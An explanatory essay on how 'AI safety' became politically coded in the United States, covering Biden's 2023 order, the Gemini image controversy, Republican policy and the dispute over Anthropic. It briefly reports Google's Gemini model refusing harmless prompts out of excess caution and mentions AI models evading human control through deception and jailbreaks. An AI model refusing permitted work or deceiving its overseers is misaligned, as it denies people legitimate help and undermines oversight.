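# Partisan coding of AI safety and the strategies proposed in response

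## What "AI safety" covers and what partisan coding means

In United States politics, "AI safety" covers three kinds of work that have different aims and mostly involve different people. The first is preventing catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence, such as a system escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. The second is fairness, mainly keeping AI systems from discriminating. The third concerns speech, meaning the rules about what a chatbot or an online platform will say. A politician who attacks or defends "AI safety" may mean any of these, and the audience may understand a different one.

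Some people who work on catastrophic AI risks fear that disputes over fairness and speech have reduced support for their work, mainly among Republicans. They disagree about how to respond. Some favor separation, which means keeping their work apart from work on fairness and speech, by anything from silence to open disavowal. Others would ally with fairness researchers. Another strategy, security reframing, is to present the work as a matter of national security, cybersecurity or technological strength. Advocates can also either build a cross-party coalition, in which Republicans and Democrats may have different reasons for their support, or rely on one party and accept the other's hostility.

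### Three kinds of work under one name

Catastrophic-risk safety ("safety" for short) is work to prevent very large harms from advanced AI, such as loss of control or AI-enabled weapons. In a typical test, an evaluator asks a new model how to make a dangerous chemical or pathogen, sometimes with its refusals switched off, and judges whether the answers would give a malicious person real help. Alignment is the closely related technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

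AI ethics is the research and advocacy field concerned with present harms such as bias, discrimination, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. A typical task is auditing a hiring tool for racial bias. The auditor submits pairs of applications that are identical except for names that suggest different races, then compares how often the software recommends each group for interview. Even a crude scoring program can fail this kind of audit.

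Content moderation consists of rules and training that limit what a platform publishes or a model writes, including measures against misinformation and hate speech. An AI company has to decide whether its chatbot will write a speech claiming that an election was stolen, or say which of two candidates is better. These are editorial judgements about what a chatbot should refuse, and nobody can settle them the way a chemist can settle whether a recipe works.

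Researchers don't use the term any more consistently. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least three senses of "AI safety" in the literature it reviewed: detecting harmful content, resisting "jailbreaks" (prompts that coax a model into producing what it should refuse), and the conduct of AI agents that can use tools and so commit fraud or leak private data. None of these is one of the three political senses, and none covers the hiring audit. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), an opinion study in Germany and the United States, treats the moderation of chatbot output as a safety measure, and its subtitle puts "alignment" and "AI moderation" in one phrase.

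One response to the term's breadth is to accept it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy as well as terrorism and autonomous systems. They think many safety researchers would agree if asked, but in practice use "safety" only for catastrophic risks from future systems. They favor the broad definition because it makes people weigh each harm on its merits. They also point out that a field's boundary affects who counts as an expert and who gets a hearing in political debate. But a broad boundary also exposes the whole field to the political opponents of any part of it.

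### The same training behind different rules

The techniques overlap too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of shaping a chatbot, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, usually following written guidelines. A separate model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that this model scores highly. The procedure is the same whether the guidelines favour an answer that withholds a nerve-agent recipe, avoids a slur or declines to endorse a candidate. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, developers can also filter training data for both hateful material and dangerous technical information, and a safety evaluation may test for either.

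The method works because judging an answer is easier than writing one, and alignment researchers also want to know what happens when models take on tasks that people can no longer judge. That question has no obvious political content, but ordinary users never encounter it. When a model refuses a request, they cannot tell whether the rule behind the refusal came from concern about weapons, concern about prejudice or somebody's politics.

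Suspicion on this point has some basis. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) describe a consistent liberal orientation in most commercial language models' answers to ethical and political questions, though they regard its causes as unsettled. A conservative who notices the lean and hears that "safety training" shaped the model can easily conclude that the training caused it. That inference is one source of the later dispute over "woke AI", but it goes further than the evidence, because a lean could come from either the guidelines or the text a model learns from.

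The overlap has limits. Refusal training may not apply to a hiring tool that ranks applications, and a test for weapons knowledge measures a model without changing it.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The people who do this work had quarrelled in public before the political parties took much interest. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It warned of "loss of control of our civilization" and asked for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research. More than 31,000 people have signed it.

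The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models. The researchers who wrote it responded within days in a statement from DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute. They called the letter's risks hypothetical and blamed longtermism, roughly the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, for drawing attention from harms already under way: worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

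The letter raised propaganda and lost jobs, so DAIR's charge that it addressed none of the ongoing harms was too strong. DAIR itself endorsed the letter's proposal for watermarking synthetic media, and both sides wanted binding rules on AI companies. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that the deeper disagreement was over how likely an uncontrollable AI is. People who think it likely see bias work as too small for the danger, while those who think the risk is negligible see the warnings as a distraction that suits the industry. Bristow and her colleagues consider the two-camp picture a false binary but grant that it shapes the debate.

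Publication records show a division similar to the two camps. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Individuals' work was less clearly divided, as 51% of authors with two or more papers had a mixed record by the same keywords.

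These disputes were mostly among people whom a Republican legislator might place on the same side, and none were between Republicans and Democrats.

### The politics of the people in the field

The best-known figures on that point come from AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research. In April 2024 it launched two surveys, one of alignment researchers and one of effective altruists, whose movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied much of the safety field's outlook. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports about 125 respondents in the first survey and about 250 in the second. Four of the alignment researchers and two of the effective altruists called themselves conservative. That is six in roughly 375, or 1.6%, which is the basis for the claim that over 98% did not identify as conservative.

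For comparison, 34% of American adult citizens placed themselves right of centre in YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* poll of late 2024. The comparison is loose because AE Studio's respondents were not all American and "conservative" is narrower than "right of centre". The respondents who were not conservative were also not all on the left. About 55% of the alignment researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent, and the rest included people whose views fitted no standard label. The combined figure is also weighted towards the larger group, and the conservative share among alignment researchers alone was about 3%.

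The sample is also open to doubt. AE Studio recruited almost everyone by posting on two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered a $40 donation to charity for each eligible response. One reader who had abandoned the survey because it was too long guessed that the people who finished it were more junior and less involved than the phrase "alignment researcher" suggests. The company replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. This reply addresses the concern about seniority better than the one about self-selection. Still, the sample would have to be badly skewed to miss a large number of conservatives, so the finding that there were few is probably right.

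It doesn't show whether their absence has harmed the field. A field whose members mostly favor one party can keep the trust of both if its subject never becomes a sign of party loyalty.

### How an issue becomes partisan

Partisan coding is the process by which people come to see an issue as belonging to one party and judge it by that association. It works largely through party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leaders stand. Voters use these cues instead of judging the policy itself. Most voters can tell whether their own side likes a rule about testing AI models, even though few can assess the rule. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes such cues as shortcuts that people use instinctively, especially when they cannot understand the science.

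Issue ownership, a separate concept, is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Democrats, for example, have long had the better reputation on the environment. Ownership may matter less than it once did. Survey research by Jamie Wright, Scott Clifford and Elizabeth Simas, which LSE (2022) summarised, found that stressing a party's ownership of an issue now matters only to independents, because partisans already think their own party is more competent.

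An issue can also be salient, meaning that many people care about it, without dividing the parties. If seven in ten Republicans and seven in ten Democrats worry about AI, the worry is widespread but not partisan. The size of a partisan gap can also depend on what a survey asks. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which drew on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were less supportive than Democrats of government regulation and of policies on AI safety and fairness, but that the two groups held more similar views of AI's effects. By 2023, a majority of the Republicans also supported regulation.

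Even a clear gap between the parties is weak evidence of partisan coding. Republicans may oppose an AI rule because they oppose most new regulation, and would do so even if no Democrat had ever mentioned it. A better test keeps the policy fixed and changes only who appears to back it, so that any change in support can be attributed to the apparent backer.

Climate change is the usual cautionary example. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls, some going back to 1986, to trace the growth of Republican doubt about climate science. They argue that signals from Democratic leaders caused much of this growth, because Republican voters rejected a position they had come to associate with the other party. If that is right, enthusiastic support from one party can turn the other party's voters against an issue. Many writers instead blame a long misinformation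 campaign by conservatives and industry, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on climate denial set the two accounts against each other. Polls over time cannot easily separate causes that grew together, but Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, supports a large role for political rhetoric with experiments and comparisons between countries. He also found that conservative doubts about evolution did not depend on such rhetoric, so not every divide over science has this origin.

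The comparison with AI is weak in several places. Climate science has a consensus, whereas researchers disagree sharply about whether an AI catastrophe is likely at all. Climate change is also one subject, while "AI safety" covers several, so a voter who dislikes the term may be rejecting speech rules without having any view on weapons testing. Republicans also have no single position on AI, so a Republican voter could take opposite cues from different parts of the party's coalition. The tech right, made up of technology investors, founders and officials allied with the party, favours light regulation and fast development. The populist right distrusts large technology companies and opposes AI on grounds of work, family, faith or local control.

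### What counts as political support

"Support" for alignment and catastrophic-risk work also takes several forms, and one can increase while another decreases. For example, a senator who is worried about these risks may hold a hearing on them and then vote against a bill to address them.

- Public funding is the money that Congress and federal agencies give to alignment research and to the testing of models.
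- Government institutes are public bodies with the staff and mandate to study AI risk. The US AI Safety Institute, for example, described its purpose as advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". Such a body can survive with a changed mission, so its existence alone says little.
- Laws include state laws as well as federal ones. Preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state AI laws, can undo support that already exists.
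- Legislators' attention shows in hearings, bills and staff time. Election money can raise or lower the price of it, notably through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.
- Public opinion covers both what people fear from AI and which policies they would accept. It can be strongly favourable for years and still decide few votes, if voters care more about something else.

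## How safety became entangled with the dispute over "woke AI"

All these kinds of support are harder to win if politicians treat testing for weapons knowledge, auditing for bias and policing speech as one programme. Between 2023 and 2026, politicians in both parties often spoke of them that way, and some combined them in official documents.

AI safety became entangled with the dispute over "woke AI" in three ways. First, Democrats put different kinds of AI work into a single order, so anyone who wanted to repeal one part had a reason to repeal the whole. Second, some officials worked on several of these kinds at once, and the same politicians courted the donors. Third, opponents of catastrophic-risk work deliberately called it left-wing or "woke", terms already in use against biased chatbots. A better-drafted bill can separate the different kinds of work, but it won't stop opponents from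 using a label they find useful.

### Biden's executive order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed his main order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on 30 October 2023. In one sentence of the opening paragraph, he listed the dangers of irresponsible AI, starting with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation and ending with national security. Under the first of the order's eight principles, that AI must be "safe and secure", Biden called for testing before release, attention to dangers in biotechnology and cybersecurity, and labels on AI-generated content. Under the fourth, AI policy had to be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights", which he linked to his earlier order on racial equity. The order therefore covered both fairness and catastrophic risk, and it included labelling, a measure against misleading content, as part of safety.

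The order placed much narrower duties on the leading AI companies. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over industry for national defence, to make companies report on any "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. For example, it might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Until officials settled on better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

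Developers of such models had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what they learned from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. For the time being, their red-teaming disclosures had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication, a list that left out bias.

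In his 2023 executive order on AI, Biden defined red-teaming as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs", and he told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the federal government, to write the guidance for companies' tests. NIST could therefore have put a discrimination test into the same mandatory report as a bioweapons test. A critic could accurately say that the order joined equity with catastrophic risk, and it is the clearest documented case of bundling the two.

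By July 2024, the order's fairness provisions had also led to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes, and to guidance on how agencies use AI in areas such as government benefits (Defense One, 2024). Neither concerned the models that the reporting duty covered.

Some of the early opposition had little to do with equity, though. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the order's length and to Biden's decision to act without Congress. In a statement in the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he argued that the order "quickly politicized this issue" and ended a growing bipartisan effort to legislate. That is one critic's opinion about the order's effects, but the objection to acting without Congress would have remained even if Biden had left equity out, because many Republicans object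 on principle to sweeping executive action by a Democratic president.

### Harris widens the definition

Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London. The British government was holding its first AI Safety Summit, which focused on risks from the most advanced models, and she was due to take part the next day.

In the White House transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris began with the dangers that concern catastrophic-risk researchers. She said AI-enabled cyberattacks and "AI-formulated bio-weapons" could endanger the existence of humanity and "demand global action". Then she turned to harms already happening. When a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same question about a woman whose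 abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, about a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and about democracy when people can't tell fact from fiction amid AI-enabled disinformation.

People who retell the speech often shorten this to "existential to whom?", but that line is not in the transcript and sounds more dismissive than what Harris said. She broadened "AI safety" beyond catastrophic risks, without denying those risks or ranking them below others. To define AI safety, she proposed, governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to those facing individuals and communities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would later defend a similarly broad definition on philosophical grounds, but in November 2023 it was the stated view of the American vice president. Her fourth example, disinformation, was the one most likely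 to alarm conservatives who already suspected the government of policing speech.

In the same speech, Harris made an announcement for each constituency. She introduced the US AI Safety Institute, which was to create standards for testing models, and said that ten philanthropies had made an initial commitment of $200 million to protect workers' rights, advance transparency, prevent discrimination, support innovation in the public interest and help build international rules. Those are mostly the aims of AI ethics, and she mentioned no grant for preventing catastrophe. The commitment is therefore weak evidence that the two fields shared funders, and better evidence that they shared a political sponsor who presented them together.

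The overlap in people is easier to document. Elizabeth Kelly worked on the executive order as a White House economic adviser, including its provisions on competition, privacy and workers. In February 2024 she became the first director of the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 she joined Anthropic, the AI company most closely associated with warnings about catastrophic risk. Careers like this are common in Washington, where few people know a new subject and those who do are hired repeatedly. But they let opponents say, with some truth, that the same people produced both the rules for workers and the tests for bioweapons.

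### Gemini's images and the word "woke"

Critics' standard example of "woke AI" came from Google, without government involvement. In February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, and users who asked for historical figures got images of people of the wrong race. The NonZero Newsletter later mentioned images of black Vikings and black American founders. Google suspended the feature within weeks. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that by then the critics who called the company "woke" included Elon Musk.

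The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Engineers had tuned the feature to avoid known failures of image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. They also wanted it to show a range of people, because Google has users all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. Two things went wrong. The tuning didn't account for prompts that already determine who should appear, so a prompt about a particular historical group produced the same variety as one about a person walking a dog. The model also became far more cautious over time than Google had intended and refused some harmless prompts.

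This complaint concerned fairness and the rules for what a model will produce, not weapons or loss of control. But Raghavan described keeping out violent images and adding ethnic variety as parts of the same tuning, and the public encountered both as the behaviour of a single product from one company.

In a March 2024 Fox News interview that Roll Call later quoted, J. D. Vance, then a Republican senator, called Google "one of the most dangerous companies in the world" and accused it of forcing left-wing bias on the country. The NonZero Newsletter presented Gemini as the main evidence for his claim that large companies build "woke" values into their models. That claim was one of his reasons for favouring open-source models, which other people can modify.

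Vance also distrusted warnings of catastrophe, but for a different reason. According to GZERO Media, he claimed that technology companies talk about existential risk as a lobbying tactic to get regulation that suits them. Some AI ethics researchers had made much the same charge during the dispute over the pause letter. In 2024 the two complaints were still separate. A person could think Gemini was absurdly biased and still take bioweapons seriously, or could dismiss existential risk without caring how Gemini depicted race.

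### The Republican platform and the censorship report

Within weeks of Biden signing the order, Donald Trump had promised to cancel it. At a rally in late 2023, Defense One reported, he also pledged to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech" of Americans. The promise became party policy the following summer. The Republican National Committee's executive committee approved the platform on 8 July 2024 and convention delegates adopted it a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*.

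The Republican Party's (2024) AI plank is two sentences long and comes between cryptocurrency and space. The party pledged to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, saying it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". They didn't specify which ideas they meant, but "Leftwing" most naturally means equity, and the reference to free speech suggests content moderation. The plank neither criticises testing for biological weapons nor proposes to keep it. Because Biden had put everything in one order, repealing it would remove the test reports along with the ideas Republicans objected to.

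House Republicans were meanwhile building a case about censorship. In February 2024, a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee published an interim report on National Science Foundation research grants. According to Harriet Hageman's *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, which gives a Republican member's view of the report, it found that universities and nonprofits had received multi-million-dollar grants to develop AI tools that could censor online speech "at scale". The Republicans objected to the use of AI for content moderation, that is, to screen what people post and determine what to restrict.

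The follow-up, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, appeared on 18 December 2024 and extended the argument to AI systems themselves. In it, the subcommittee presented federal influence over how companies develop their models as an attempt to control what those models can say. If government involvement in designing a model is a kind of censorship, then any federal body that advises developers on harm can be suspected of it, whatever the harm.

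The day before, a bipartisan House task force on AI had released a 253-page report with 89 recommendations. Its co-chairs were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, welcomed the report's recognition of "the serious risks of discrimination and bias" in AI, especially in police use of facial recognition. A Republican could still put his name to a document that treated bias as a real problem, in the same week that colleagues described federal work on AI harms as a threat to free speech.

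### The revocation and Vance's speech in Paris

Trump revoked Biden's entire order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended both the equity principle and the requirement to report tests for weapons and loss of control.

Three days later he signed a replacement, which called for AI systems free of ideological bias. It also directed three officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the old order (Federal Register, 2025). One was the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a new post that went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist and a leading figure of the tech right. The review covered work on catastrophic risk without singling it out, and the AI Safety Institute continued to operate while officials decided what to keep.

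The new administration first explained itself to a foreign audience on 11 February 2025, when Vice President Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he began, noting that safety had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He had come to talk about opportunity. He was referring to the British summit at which Harris had represented the United States, so he was setting aside safety in the catastrophic sense, at least in name. He said nations would win the future of AI by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

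Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists removing ideological bias as one of four separate priorities in the speech, alongside keeping American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, and pursuing growth that helps workers. To illustrate the bias, Vance returned to the Gemini incident of a year earlier. Mannes's *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?* reproduces the passage in which he recalled image generators "trying to tell us that George Washington was black" and promised that American systems would be free of such bias. Mannes found the reasoning muddled because Vance objected to what the models produced while insisting on free speech. The two aims are in tension, since a government that decides which outputs count as biased is also making a decision about content.

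Vance put testing for dangerous capabilities and "woke" AI under one general complaint about excessive caution in a short speech. A listener could easily come away thinking they were the same, although he never claimed in these passages that such testing was woke. He also said, in a qualification that many accounts omit, that his position didn't mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

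The governments on the other side also combined safety with inclusion and sustainability. The summit's declaration, which scores of countries signed but the United States did not, included a pledge to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy" and a call for AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet" (Fortune, 2025). An administration that objected to "inclusive" or "sustainable" couldn't sign the declaration to endorse only its commitment to safety.

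### NIST's instructions and the order on "woke AI"

A month later, in March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had revised the cooperative research agreement signed by outside partners in its AI Safety Institute's consortium. The new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills that partners were to contribute. It also dropped tools for authenticating content and tracking its origin, and added the priority of "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Reducing ideological bias had been Vance's theme in Paris, and "human flourishing" had appeared in the Republican platform.

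In this one edit, the agency removed from the contract every sense of "safety" that Biden had joined in his order. But the contract's language is poor evidence of what researchers went on to do. Partners could still test models for dangerous capabilities under the new wording, and the institute survived, though the administration renamed it that June.

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two standards for the large language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" covers factual accuracy and candour about uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as the main ideology to keep out, and one of its examples, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, is clearly Gemini.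 Agencies were to write the standards into their contracts and could charge a vendor for removing a model that broke them. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for agencies in December 2025.

When officials had to write detailed instructions, they could distinguish safety from fairness and content. The order targeted only the last two, and nothing in it forbids developers to train a model to refuse help with a nerve agent. It also leaves companies free to sell whatever they like to private customers. In an AI Action Plan published the same day, the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on managing AI risk, and also asked the renamed institute to evaluate advanced models for national security dangers.

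In the autumn of 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, under its Republican chairman Ted Cruz, published *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a long attack on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Both chambers of Congress had voted unanimously in 2018 to create CISA, which protects federal networks and critical infrastructure. The report accuses the agency of drifting from that task into pressing social media companies to remove lawful posts, partly through meetings with the companies and partly through nonprofit partners. Applying the same concern to AI, the committee recommended that Congress pass safeguards before it considers any new AI regulation. The safeguards would stop federal AI programmes from "curtailing speech in the name of addressing so-called harms", and the committee named the former AI Safety Institute as one of the programmes to restrain.

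The committee directed a complaint about content moderation at the institute that tests models for catastrophic risk. It argued by analogy with an agency that, like the institute, had started with a narrow security mission and support from both parties. The argument didn't depend on anything the institute had done.

### Sacks, the Pentagon and Anthropic

By 2025 some of the argument had moved from rules to the politics of the people who build AI. Vance told a Bitcoin conference that May that some people saw cryptocurrency as a conservative technology and AI as "a left-leaning or a communist technology". He said this might be too simple but had some truth to it, because very smart left-wing people in technology tended to be drawn to AI, according to eWeek's *JD Vance at Bitcoin Event Weighs In On Whether AI Is Communist*.

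In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In regulatory capture, a company bends public rules to its own advantage. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Sacks also called the company "left-wing" and accused it of employing Democratic-aligned staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda".

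Anthropic had been warning about the dangers of advanced AI and arguing for regulation, including by the states. The target was therefore safety work on catastrophic risk, but the language came from the dispute over bias and from party politics. The claim about staff had some basis, as Kelly's career shows. The phrase "the old Biden AI agenda" mattered more, because to a Republican audience that agenda meant the equity provisions that the 2024 platform had condemned. There was also evidence against the charge of partisanship by February 2026, when Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that planned to back candidates from both parties.

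Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, offers a reason to think Sacks did this partly as a strategy, and not simply because he saw the field that way. Leicht finds it odd that Sacks concentrated on safety advocates, who are more favourable to technology than most of the tech right's opponents, when populists worried about jobs and children are much more hostile to it. He argues that attacking safety advocates carried little political risk because no Republican senator belonged to their movement, whereas attacking people worried about jobs would have started a fight inside the party. Leicht also thinks the tech right understands the technology well, which makes confusion a less likely explanation.

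This is an inference from incentives, and Leicht doesn't claim that it is a full explanation. He also gives weight to old feuds within Silicon Valley and to mistakes by the safety movement, including some hasty political alliances. Sacks may also have believed what he said. Still, his campaign against Anthropic is the best available example of an opponent choosing the label. He was a senior official with expert knowledge, and he repeatedly applied it to a company he objected to mainly because it argued for regulation.

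Trump later used the word "woke" in a dispute over military use of AI. Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a designation intended for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Anthropic still joined the voluntary accord on AI that Trump signed with six companies that September.

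Anthropic's two limits concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, not racial variety in images or what a chatbot says about elections. Surveillance is a traditional concern of AI ethics and of many conservatives. Autonomous weapons raise the question of human control, which also recurs in work on catastrophic risk. The practical issue was whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its product, and a defence official could object to that without any view on bias. Two years after the Gemini controversy, "woke" had come to describe a company that refused the administration something it wanted.

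Some Republicans had distrusted safety work because it was tied to work on equity, but pressure on the left to keep the two together continued. In July 2026 the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* assessed a new federal order on AI and security. The foundation approved of stronger cyber defence for hospitals, banks and utilities, which it called a public good that reaches black communities along with everyone else. But it objected that Trump had treated federal AI policy as a matter of security and innovation alone and had said nothing about equity, civil rights or discrimination by algorithms. It saw this as the latest step in a rollback that began when Trump revoked Biden's order.

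## The case for separating safety from AI ethics and content moderation

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation wanted equity restored to federal AI policy. Advocates of separation want catastrophic-risk safety to stand on its own, because they think its ties to equity and speech rules have cost it Republican support. They don't have to believe that AI ethics is wrong or unimportant. Their argument is about votes, and it runs roughly like this:

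1. Republicans see AI ethics and content moderation as left-wing causes.
2. When safety appears beside those causes, in a bill, an organisation or one person's public statements, it picks up the same reputation.
3. Safety needs votes from both parties.
4. So the association costs safety more than it brings.

The three premises are all empirical, and the evidence for them is uneven. The claim about how Republicans see AI ethics is well supported for party leaders, who used the phrase "Radical Leftwing ideas" in their 2024 platform and later issued an executive order against "woke AI". The claim fits work on bias and misinformation better than it fits the whole field, since many conservatives also worry about surveillance and the power of large technology companies.

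The claim that the reputation spreads is harder to establish. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Public-facing censorship is safety theater* wrote that researchers think they are reducing the risk of extinction while the public thinks they are automating partisan censorship, but this is one person's impression of public opinion. The Senate Commerce Committee's attack on the former AI Safety Institute is firmer evidence, because the committee applied a complaint about content moderation to a body that tests AI models for weapons risks. A general dislike of regulation could also explain some of that hostility, however. State legislatures have produced bills with and without fairness provisions, which offer a better comparison.

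Whether AI safety needs support from both parties depends partly on where the vote takes place. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, and a president can veto what passes. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how populist Republicans helped defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a bill by 99 votes to one. In California, Democrats can pass a bill without any Republican votes. The need for both parties also depends on how soon someone expects dangerous AI. Someone who expects it within a few years, rather than in thirty, can't wait for several elections and has to deal with whichever party holds power now.

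Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises show that associating safety with AI ethics loses votes, but the association also brings allies, and separation is justified only if those allies are worth less than the lost votes. That is partly a value judgement, because someone who thinks catastrophe is likely will give up more on fairness for one extra vote than someone who thinks it is unlikely. The argument also depends on the assumption that separation would remove the association, and most of the objections concern that assumption.

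### Ball's complaint about "everything is everything"

Dean Ball, a policy analyst sceptical of most AI regulation, made the conservative version of the case just after the 2024 election. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* (Ball, 2024), he criticised what he called "everything is everything" liberalism, in which a government tries to use each action to advance nearly all its other priorities. A programme to build semiconductor factories, for example, also has to fight climate change, address systemic racism and create union jobs. He argued that this slows projects and turns technical questions into cultural ones.

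Ball's main example from AI was NIST's Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. It sorts bias into three categories, one of which covers the ways people misread an AI system's output. It also recommends that companies consult a long list of groups, including environmental organisations, about how to balance equity, the planet and the economy. Ball did not much object to this as optional advice, but legislators had begun to cite the framework in state bills, sometimes as a minimum standard for compliance. He thought such a broad duty would let government intervene in almost any commercial use of AI. He argued that the approach had already turned many Republicans against AI safety, so much that some wanted to disband the AI Safety Institute.

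Ball suspects the habit has structural causes. He draws on the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who describe the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, he said Democratic AI policy is "written by committee". An advocate has to make separate cases for AI risk to the teachers' unions, civil rights groups and environmentalists.

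Ball documents the bundling well, since the passages he objects to are in the framework. He offers no poll or roll-call vote to show its effect on Republicans, and later events give his diagnosis mixed support. In 2025 he was the main staff writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, which asked NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from the framework. If those passages had turned Republicans against safety, their hostility should have eased once the administration disowned them. The Senate Commerce Committee still attacked the former AI Safety Institute that autumn. Attitudes may take longer than a few months to change, but the attack suggests that some opponents had other reasons.

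Ball still wants safety people to address some present-day harms. He told 80,000 Hours that protecting children from chatbots requires much the same measures as preventing biological or cyber attacks. In both cases a company has to write clear rules about what its model may do, make the model resist attempts to trick it, monitor use, and decide when to alert a human. He objects to adding progressive causes to AI policy, but child safety has strong support on the right. He has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies that such rules would govern, to build a team on frontier AI policy, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

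### Neither joining AI ethics nor fighting it

People in the effective altruism movement have reached more cautious versions of the same position. One contributor to the EA Forum feared that AI safety could become partisan the way gun control did, leaving one party opposed to it on principle. Until the late 1970s, gun control was mostly a crime-prevention question for policymakers and experts. In 1977, activists at the National Rifle Association's convention shifted the group's focus from hunting and marksmanship to the right to bear arms. The issue became a matter of party and identity, and states later passed much stronger laws in both directions. Even if AI safety went the same way, some measures would probably keep wide support, as keeping guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders has.

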